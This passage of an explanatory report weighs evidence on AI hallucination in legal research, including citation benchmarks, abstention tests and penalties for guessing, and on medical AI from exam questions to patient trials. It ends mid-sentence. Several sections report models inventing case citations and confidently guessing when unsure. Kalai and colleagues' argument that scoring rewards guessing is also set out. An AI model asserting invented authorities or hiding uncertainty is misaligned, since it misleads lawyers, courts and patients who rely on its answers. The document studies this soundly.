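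Companies that sell legal research software responded to this problem with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a database of real cases and statutes and gives the model what it finds along with the question. One company advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such products and found that they still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't say what the answer claims, so the advertisement could still have been literally true.

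Later evidence suggests that retrieval helps, but specialist products no longer have a clear lead. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students using a legal tool with retrieval invented about as much material as those without AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but included invented material. In a separate comparison of products from July 2025, ChatGPT answered 80 per cent of questions accurately and the specialist tools 78 to 81 per cent.

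People still get into trouble using specialist tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal claims from Westlaw's AI tool without checking them.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

The most direct test of whether newer models invent fewer cases is *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026). They collected court filings containing invented citations, worked out what each filer had probably asked a model for, and turned those requests into 92 prompts. One is a request for an objection to a magistrate's recommendation that a woman with almost no income pay the court's filing fee.

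The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-3.5 and four of GPT-4o, all released between late 2023 and late 2025. Each had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked them all in two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its *reporter reference*, the volume and page number where a reader can find it.

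| Model | Share of citations hallucinated |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% |
| Best version of GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 6.57% |

GPT-3.5's record is badly out of date as evidence against ChatGPT, since even GPT-5.1 makes about a quarter as many errors per citation as GPT-3.5. But a lawyer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 would have got about five times as many invented cases.

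Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of eight results is harsh, because the best result probably reflects some luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.001, which remains convincing after allowing for all 28 possible comparisons between eight models. The choice of prompts doesn't explain the gap either. The prompts came from filings in which some earlier model had already failed, which should have put the older models at a disadvantage if it had any effect.

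The rate per citation also understates the work for whoever has to check. If each model wrote one document per prompt, the average document had about 11 citations. With errors falling at random, the chance that such a document contains at least one bad citation is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − error rate)^11

This gives about 13 per cent for the best GPT-4o version and 53 per cent for GPT-5.1. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, so the true shares would be lower. But the newer models wrote more citations per document and chose more obscure cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark judgments, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. An obscure case may suit the client's argument better, but it takes longer to verify.

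Some of the errors may also be less serious than "hallucinated" suggests. A citation to a real case with one wrong digit in its volume number would count as hallucinated. When Liu and colleagues tested a citation checker on briefs from before ChatGPT existed, they found more than ten mistakes by human authors, including a citation to volume 216 instead of 276. They didn't measure how often lawyers make such errors when writing the same documents.

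In describing their experiment, Liu and colleagues don't mention whether the models could search the web. They identify the models by the names OpenAI uses for its programming interface, where a model can't search unless the tester turns searching on, so the models were probably working from memory. In a summary for a general audience, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they limit their conclusion to free and low-cost models.

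The experiment is therefore good evidence that a new release won't necessarily invent less than the last, but weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, especially when they can look things up. The paper's conclusion that the trends "will not self-correct as models improve" goes further than the data, because the experiment ends with GPT-5.1. Running the same 92 prompts on GPT-6 Astra, with and without search, would answer the question much better than arguing about the old results.

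### Answering from memory and looking things up

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, turned 1,000 American judgments into research questions and asked 21 models, with no access to search, to name the cases that the court had cited. This tested how well the models recall volume and page numbers, which a lawyer without a library would also struggle to do.

The score, called *F1*, combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list, and *recall* is the share of the court's list that the model names:

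F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the court cited ten cases and the model lists five, one of which is right, precision is 0.2, recall is 0.1 and F1 is about 0.13, or 13 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 6.8. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.8, compared with 1.5 for a model in the same family with about a ninth as many parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned).

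A model could name a real and relevant case and get no credit because the court didn't mention it, so these scores don't show that 93 per cent of the citations were invented. A sensible lawyer also wouldn't attempt this task without a database.

More worryingly, the models rarely declined to answer. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 per cent of answers that scored 40 or less named a specific case. For the exception, GPT-5 mini, the figure was 89 per cent. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to act as legal experts and list the cases directly. Chen and colleagues then told three small models not to guess if they were unsure. The share of low-scoring answers that named a case fell from 100 to 63 per cent for one model and from 90 to 70 per cent for another, and hardly changed for the third. None of the three gave more correct citations, since the instruction couldn't supply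 knowledge they lacked.

Some of the benchmark's other results are hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a tiny model, scored 53 at naming the case behind an anonymised story, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42. The tiny model is almost certainly not better at recalling case law. It's more likely that GPT-4o mini, which graded the answers, gave credit where it shouldn't have.

Models perform differently when they can look up sources. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models released between February and June 2026 a web search tool, a case-law database and up to three hours per question. Fifteen practising American attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, helped write and review the 413 questions. Each question took about four hours of their time.

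One question is whether a Virginia haulage company can stop making payments on two refrigerated trailers that it leases through a finance company. The compressors fail after four months, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the lease says that the company must keep paying whatever happens. This question has 12 grading criteria, compared with an average of about nine. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and all its sources check out.

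| Model | Fully correct from memory | Fully correct with tools | Share of marks from memory | Share of marks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | 30.8% | 60.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

The weakest model with tools beat the strongest without them. The source check may exaggerate the difference, since a model working from memory can easily get a web address wrong, but tools also raised most models' share of marks by more than 20 percentage points. For a lawyer worried about invented cases, giving a model a good database may therefore matter more than waiting for the next release. Newer models can still help: Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, did no better than Gemini 3.1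 Pro from memory, but with tools it gave fully correct answers 10 percentage points more often.

The answers might seem better to a user than the 42.9 per cent pass rate suggests, because a model that met each of nine criteria 91 per cent of the time, with its misses falling at random, would pass about 43 per cent of questions. But across all the models, answers missed a central point on 29.5 per cent of questions, and these answers made up about 41 per cent of all failures. A further 4.3 per cent of answers met every criterion but failed the source check. On the trailer question, for example, Kimi K2.6 used its tools 174 times and met all 12 criteria but cited no authority.

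The model passed 20 per cent of the questions that required it to reconcile conflicting authorities, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Pass rates also varied by area of law, from 44 per cent in health law to 15 per cent in family law, so a family lawyer who relied on the overall average would expect too much.

Drozdov and colleagues ran each model only once per question and used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. In a test, its grades matched those of the majority of three attorneys on 87 per cent of criteria, slightly more often than individual attorneys agreed with one another. The study's largest gap is that it doesn't report how often a lawyer with the same tools and three hours would meet every criterion. It therefore shows that these models' research needs checking, but not that the research is worse than a junior associate's.

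### When no authority fits

Most legal benchmarks include a right answer for every question, so they can't show whether a model recognises when there isn't one. Demir changed an existing benchmark, CaseHOLD, to test this. Each CaseHOLD item is a passage from a judgment that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's *holding* (what the court decided) removed. The model must choose the missing holding from five options.

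Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. He then tested six ordinary language models and four *decision models*, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
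|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev (a decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

A comparison of OpenAI's two small models partly supports the view that newer models are better. GPT-6 Luna chose a wrong holding about 18 percentage points less often than GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and hardly ever declined to answer without good reason. But it answered two-thirds of the questions that had no right answer, and Claude Haiku 5.5, also a recent model, answered four-fifths.

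Jev's low rate of wrong choices is less impressive given that it also declined to answer about a quarter of the questions it should have answered. A test of abstention has to report both rates, because a model that declined every question would never choose a wrong holding but would be useless.

Most of the ordinary models were small and cheap, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning setting above none. Gemini 3.8 Flash was by far the most expensive of the six and also did best, so the leading models might do better. More reasoning is less certain to help. AbstentionBench, a 2025 study of twenty datasets that Demir cites, found that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining to answer. The test also gives the models a shortlist of tempting wrong answers, which a real search might not do. No lawyers took the test, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

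### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models are in the same position as a student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and should guess because mistakes aren't penalised. As Demir summarises the paper, classifying statements as valid or invalid inevitably produces some errors, and these persist because training and evaluation reward guessing.

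Under ordinary scoring, a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, which is more than it would get for "I don't know" even when p is 1 per cent.

Now suppose that an examiner wants answers only when the model is more than t confident, where t might be 75 per cent. The examiner can achieve this by deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer:

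average score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

A correct answer scores 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, answering raises its expected score only if p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A mistake loses 3 points when t is 75 per cent and 9 points when t is 90 per cent.

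An invented example shows how much the choice of scoring matters. Two models each know 60 of 100 answers well enough to get 57 right. On the other 40, they have a one-in-four chance. One model guesses all 40 and the other declines:

| | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67 | 57 |
| Wrong | 33 | 3 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 67 | 57 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −32 | 48 |

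The guessing model scores ten points higher on an ordinary leaderboard, but it is much worse for a lawyer because it produces eleven times as many false answers. A developer who releases whichever version scores higher will release the one that guesses.

On this argument, a model could become more accurate without becoming better at declining, which is the pattern Zhou and colleagues found in models from 2020 to 2023. The problem may not be permanent, because developers can change how they score models. But a penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model is calibrated, so that its confidence at least roughly matches how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95 per cent confident in an invented case will answer even with a 9-point penalty.

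The right penalty depends on the work. Demir compares the harm from a wrong citation with the harm from an unnecessary look-up, and tries ratios of 1, 5 and 10. By the rule above, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 points would make answering worthwhile only above 50, 83 and 91 per cent confidence. He chose the ratios for illustration and knows of no study that has measured the actual harm in legal research. A solicitor might set the ratio at 1 when she wants a starting point for her own reading, but should set it much higher when she is about to file a brief.

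### Checking one model's answer with another

A second model may have different weaknesses from the first, so a disagreement between the two can show a lawyer where to look.

Demir tested this by accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a decision model from Perplexity, an AI search company, chose the same option. Everything else went to a person. The results below are for 1,000 items, in which a justified warning that no holding fits counts as correct:

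| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if the second model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 785 | 780 |
| Wrong citation | 184 | 94 |
| Sent to a person although a correct holding was there | 30 | 127 |

The second model halved the number of wrong citations and added about 1 per cent to the cost. A lawyer would have to do 97 more look-ups to avoid 90 wrong citations, which is well worth the effort if a wrong citation could lead to a court penalty.

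Agreement still doesn't prove that an answer is right, since the two models agreed on a wrong holding in 94 of the 1,000 items. In one example from the paper, all six ordinary models chose the same wrong holding, probably because its wording resembled the passage. Models that learned from much the same text can share a mistake, so asking a third or fourth model might only make a lawyer more confident in the wrong answer.

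Another approach is to give a second model the finished document and ask it to check the citations against a database. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from real appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them, and the other 300 were descriptions of cases written by models. In the table, the first five rows show the share of errors that each checker found, and the last row shows its precision:

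| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Share of warnings that were right | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 found every invented case, so a lawyer who can run such a checker has little excuse for citing one in a filing. GPT-5 was less dependable on misused cases, and its score of 83.2 per cent on them may be too favourable. In the full set, many errors of this kind came from the 300 descriptions written by models. Of those, 258 were wrong, so a checker that flagged everything would do well on them.

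About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were also false alarms. The proportion would probably be higher in a careful firm, where far fewer than half the passages contain an error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the newer model, gave fewer false alarms but missed more errors of every kind. The two systems used different software and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which model is the better checker. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer the system with fewer false alarms, while a lawyer checking her own brief would do better with the one that misses fewer errors.

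Some of the failures were due more to limited access to judgments than to the models. Many American judgments are available only in paid databases, and free copies often lack the official page numbers. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 66 per cent of them invented, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-5, which more often checked other sources first. A better model therefore makes fewer of these errors, but it can't confirm a page number that is missing from the sources it can access.

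### What a count of court cases measures

People who argue that the problem is getting worse often cite a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026 alone. The total has clearly grown quickly. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the models' error rate has grown with it, because the number of recorded matters depends on several things at once:

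recorded matters = filings × share written with AI × share of those with an error that nobody caught before filing × share that a court notices and the database records

Suppose that AI use in filings quadruples, the share of those filings with an error the filer missed halves, and courts become 1.5 times as likely to notice such errors. The number of filings in which courts find errors would then triple (4 × 0.5 × 1.5), even though the models and their users had together become twice as reliable. All three changes are plausible. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and many people who represent themselves use chatbots because they can't afford a lawyer. Cheaper drafting may also increase the number and length of filings, and a longer filing has more citations that could be wrong.

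The count also can't show which models were responsible unless each record identifies the version the filer used. A 2026 brief could have come from an old free model or from the latest one with a database attached.

In 933 of the matters in the database, or 42 per cent, someone cited a real authority for a claim that it doesn't support. The true share is probably higher, because anyone can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but a court has to read a real one to learn that it doesn't support the claim. If newer models stop inventing cases and start misusing real ones, fewer errors may be discovered even if just as many reach the courts.

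A fair comparison over time would require taking a random sample of filings from each year, checking every citation, and asking the filers which model they used and whether it could search. Until then, the database is strong evidence that people still file work they haven't checked, but it can only weakly indicate whether the newest models make fewer mistakes.

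## Checking whether good test results carry over to medical practice

A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation in minutes, but a doctor may not learn for days whether a diagnosis was right, and the patient may get the wrong treatment in the meantime. A hospital therefore needs more than a good test score before relying on a model. The evidence comes in stages, and each stage can answer a different objection.

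### Six stages of evidence

Suppose that a hospital is considering a model that suggests diagnoses for people with chest pain. It could look for six kinds of evidence:

| Stage | What researchers do | Objection that a good result would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Give the model questions from licensing exams | It lacks medical knowledge |
| Written cases | Give it a tidy description of a patient, called a *vignette* | It can't reason through a difficult case |
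| Real records | Give it the notes that staff wrote at the time | It copes only with tidy cases |
| Simulated consultations | Make it get the facts from an actor or another program | It can't find out what nobody has told it |
| Use by patients or clinicians | Let people use it, and score what they decide | People can't get good answers out of it, or don't recognise them |
| Patient outcomes | Compare the health of patients treated with and without it | It doesn't help patients, or it harms them |

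A poor result at an early stage can be enough to reject a model, but a good one only justifies going on to the next stage.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies published between 2024 and 2026. In all eight, the AI system working alone scored higher than the doctors. According to the comment, however, such results don't establish that the systems are safe or effective in caring for real patients.

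### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same cases

Few medical studies compare two generations of models with each other and with doctors. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-4 and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The researchers gave o1-preview several sets of cases that earlier researchers had used to test GPT-4, doctors or both.

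The best-known set of cases comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of puzzling patients and their final diagnoses. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. The other sets consist of teaching cases and vignettes.

| Test | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Doctors without AI | Clear gain over GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 published cases: exact or very close diagnosis on the list | 72.9% | 88.6% | Not compared on this set | Yes |
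| 20 teaching cases: full marks for written reasoning | 59% | 98% | 35% (senior doctors) | Yes |
| 5 vignettes on what to do next (median score) | 42% | 89% | 34% | Yes |
| 6 diagnostic vignettes (median score) | 92% | 97% | 74% | No |

The largest gain was on the five vignettes about *management*, deciding on the next tests and treatment. After allowing for differences between cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that o1-preview scored 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4, with a plausible range of 29 to 53. By the end of 2024, it was out of date to say that language models were little better than doctors at planning care, though someone who had tested only GPT-4 could reasonably have concluded that.

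The 41-point difference strongly supports the claim that newer models have answered an old objection, but it is based on only five patient cases. The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors also came from an earlier study, so the comparison wasn't made under identical conditions. The result is evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't measure how much better a hospital's own treatment plans would be.

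GPT-4 had already scored 92 per cent on the six diagnostic vignettes, which left little room for improvement. Six cases were also too few to show which model was better, since the plausible difference ranged from 19 points in GPT-4's favour to 28 points in o1-preview's. On the 70 published cases, o1-preview clearly improved on GPT-4 overall, doing better on 17 and equally well on 48, but it did worse on five.

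The models might have seen some of the published cases during training. To check, the researchers compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8 per cent of the older cases and 73.5 per cent of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The six diagnostic vignettes have never been public, so memory is unlikely to explain the high scores on them.

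Another test involved estimating probabilities, such as the chance that a patient has heart disease after a particular test result. The researchers compared the answers with estimates that experts had drawn from the medical literature. The two models did about equally well overall, while the 553 clinicians' estimates varied much more widely. A patient who sees two doctors may also get two different answers, which is relevant when weighing doctors' complaints that models are inconsistent.

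The study first appeared in December 2024 as a preprint called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The version in *Science* does not use the word "superhuman" in its title.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

Vignettes leave out much of the clutter in a real medical record, and somebody has usually chosen which facts to include. Brodeur and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with the records of 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. This time they tested the full version of o1 and the older GPT-4o.

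Each model and two senior internal medicine doctors read what staff had recorded by each of three points in the patient's stay and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other senior doctors then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
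|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when staff decide how urgent the case is | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor has seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 listed the right diagnosis for 51 of the 76 patients, and the better of the two doctors did so for 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients. The model's advantage was greatest when there was least information, which suggests that software can be useful without a complete file, contrary to common belief. But at triage o1 still failed to list the right diagnosis for 25 patients, and someone who acted on its first suggestion alone would presumably have been wrong more often.

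The blinding worked well, though not perfectly. When asked whether a person or a model had written each list, one of the two graders answered "can't tell" 94.4 per cent of the time and the other 83.6 per cent. The second grader guessed correctly for 15.2 per cent of all lists, which means that more than nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right. Any bias this caused would have affected only about one list in six. A bigger source of uncertainty is that the graders gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists.

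The doctors in the comparison also had only the text, whereas a doctor in the department can see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear that she is struggling to breathe. Brodeur and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the focus on internal and emergency medicine. They also call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment immediately and who can go home. A model could be better at diagnosis without being any safer at making those decisions.

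### Making the model ask for the facts

In both written cases and medical records, someone else has already questioned the patient and ordered the tests. Doctors who say that models lack context often mean that models can't do these two tasks.

Google has tested its medical AI systems in consultations with actors playing patients. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, one system ranked the right diagnosis first in 78 per cent of 159 text conversations, compared with 66 per cent for primary care doctors. A later system could also examine skin photographs and heart tracings, and its first three diagnoses included the right one in 80 per cent of consultations, compared with 68 per cent for doctors. In a third study, which followed imaginary patients over several visits, the system's first-visit treatment plans were appropriate 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72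 per cent for doctors. The doctors weren't used to consulting by typed messages, which probably lowered their scores.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test that uses software in place of a patient actor. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the *gatekeeper*, has the whole case file and gives out a fact only when the doctor or system specifically asks for it.

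If the file doesn't contain a test's result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. The researchers first had it reply "not available", but this hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged only eight as possible problems, and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model marks the final answer, and the software estimates what all the tests would have cost.

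Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper options and one checks the others' work. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

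*Science* published a newer version of the study on 22 October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the system used GPT-5 and solved 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors solved 36.1 per cent. On 325 cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors 46.8 per cent.

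The headline figure of "four times" depends on forbidding doctors to look anything up. Doctors solved about 22 per cent of the difficult cases without reference materials and 36 per cent with them, so the system was a little over twice as accurate as doctors who could use them. In the 2025 version, doctors could not use outside resources because the cases are available online. That is a sensible precaution in a test, but doctors can look things up at work.

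The doctors also worked alone, and none of them were specialists. In a large hospital, a generalist with such a puzzling patient would usually ask a specialist or a team. The comparison is more realistic for a remote clinic, where there may be nobody to ask.

The 304 cases include no healthy people and nobody with a trivial complaint, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease that isn't there. Suppose that five of every 1,000 people who see a doctor about a headache have bleeding around the brain. A system with an excellent record on difficult published cases could catch all five but also raise the alarm for 10 per cent of the others, producing about 105 alarms, of which about 100 would be false.

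The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they were also selected. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they include only patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and leave out those who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the official diagnosis in 13 (18 per cent). If the official diagnoses in the remaining cases were wrong about as often, the system's true accuracy could be noticeably higher or lower than its score.

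Those records come from Beth Israel Deaconess, the same hospital that supplied Brodeur and colleagues' 76 patients. Two studies that agree are less convincing if both depend on how one hospital's staff write their notes. Other hospitals should test a model on their own records before using it, particularly if their staff write in another language or their patients have different diseases.

### How much a specialised system adds

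Companies that sell specialised medical software often claim that it is safer or more accurate than a general model. Microsoft's results allow a comparison. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt solved 78.9 per cent of the difficult cases without the panel. The panel added only about four percentage points, but it also cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. On the emergency cases, it made no significant difference to accuracy or cost.

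Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, gained much more from the panel. It solved 46.4 per cent of the difficult cases alone and nearly 69 per cent with it. This was still about ten percentage points below GPT-5 alone, so the choice of model mattered more here than the software around it.

The results for GPT-5.5 complicate this picture. Inc. Russia reports the following approximate scores:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
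|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, model alone | 79% | 72% |
| Difficult cases, with the panel | 83% | 87% |
| Emergency cases, with the panel | 80% | 85% |

The newer model solved about 21 fewer of the 304 difficult cases than the one it replaced when both worked without the panel, but about 11 more when both used it. A hospital that switched to the newer model could therefore have lost accuracy if it used the model on its own, but would have gained some if it used Microsoft's software. The simple prompt may have suited GPT-5 better, or GPT-5.5 may have stopped asking questions too soon, but we can't tell which from the published scores alone.

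These comparisons come from the company that makes the panel, and they don't cover other specialised products, such as tools that search medical journals. According to smartmania.cz's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*, the paper also didn't test the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5). A specialised tool's advantage may shrink or grow with each release, so a buyer should ask for a comparison with a current general model given the same sources and a reasonable prompt.

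### Keeping other possibilities open

A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain may think a heart attack is most likely, but she also has to consider a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, because drugs that treat a heart attack can kill someone with a tear. A good diagnosis requires her to name the most likely disease and keep the dangerous alternatives in mind until she has ruled them out.

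Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 clinical vignettes in *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (2026). The models were strong at giving the final diagnosis but weaker at keeping other possible diagnoses under consideration. The paper appeared in *JAMA Network Open*, and M3 Global Research cites it alongside the *Science* study of o1.

This is consistent with the good results for o1, because Brodeur and colleagues counted a list of diagnoses as successful if it included the right one, whatever else was on it. A list with the right diagnosis and four implausible ones would pass, and so would one that included the right diagnosis but left out a dangerous possibility that was later ruled out.

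o1-preview no longer had a clear lead when the same researchers looked at diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Its typical list at triage included 92 per cent of these diagnoses, which wasn't significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. In a quarter of cases, it included 62 per cent or fewer. The test had only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real improvement. Even so, this is the clearest sign in the study that a large gain in average performance may not bring an equal gain in safety.

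A benchmark called NOHARM measured the danger more directly. It used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and specialists rated how helpful or harmful each possible recommendation would be. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the worst of 31 models made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22.2 per cent of cases. A model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on other medical and general benchmarks. A hospital shouldn't assume that the worst result from a 2025 study applies to a current model, but it should ask for a model's safety results as well as its diagnostic score.

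### When patients ask the questions

Most people who use a language model for medical advice have no medical training, but they have to decide what to tell it and what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that they were the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had in mind. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

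The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time.

The people with models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of the people with models named one, then about 47 per cent of the control group did.

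The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost:

| Step | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | About 95% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a person | About 69% |
| The person includes one in the final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The first loss happened partly because people left things out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were right, and people were not very good at telling which ones. A model that names the right disease among several wrong ones gets full credit in many medical tests but may be of little use to a patient.

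The trial also supports the complaint about inconsistency. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real users did. The models often scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about conditions for which fewer than 20 per cent of users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results also didn't reliably show which scenarios real people would find easy.

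This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's simulation. Its gatekeeper answers every specific question accurately and in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer. Another difference is that Microsoft and Google scored the system's diagnosis, while Bean and colleagues scored what the person concluded, which is closer to what determines whether somebody calls an ambulance.

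The trial tested old models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, before reasoning models were widely available, and published the paper in 2026. They accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A current model could plausibly reduce both losses by asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned and by ending with one clear instruction, though it couldn't make the user follow that instruction.

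Repeating the study with current models would also require a new control group. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so people who only use a search engine in 2026 may be using a language model too. The volunteers were also acting out a scenario, so they were probably calmer than real patients, but they couldn't feel the pain they were describing.

### From accurate answers to healthier patients

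Even a system that real patients and doctors use well might not improve anyone's health. A correct diagnosis makes no difference if the doctor would have reached it an hour later anyway, or if no treatment exists. It can do harm if it leads to a risky test for a condition that would never have caused trouble.

Researchers have begun to test these systems during real care. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 in which patients used Google's AMIE system during real urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital. Patients who agree will use its system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

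Microsoft's design is a safe way to start because the doctors remain in charge. Unlike Microsoft's simulation, it could show whether the system works with frightened, forgetful or confused people. But since every patient gets the usual treatment, it can't show whether following the system's advice would have made them better or worse. If the system and the doctor disagree, the researchers will also need later evidence, such as a test result, to decide which was right.

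To measure the effect on health, researchers would have to assign some patients or clinics at random to care with the model and others to care without it. Such trials need to be large, because serious harm from a wrong diagnosis is fairly uncommon. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

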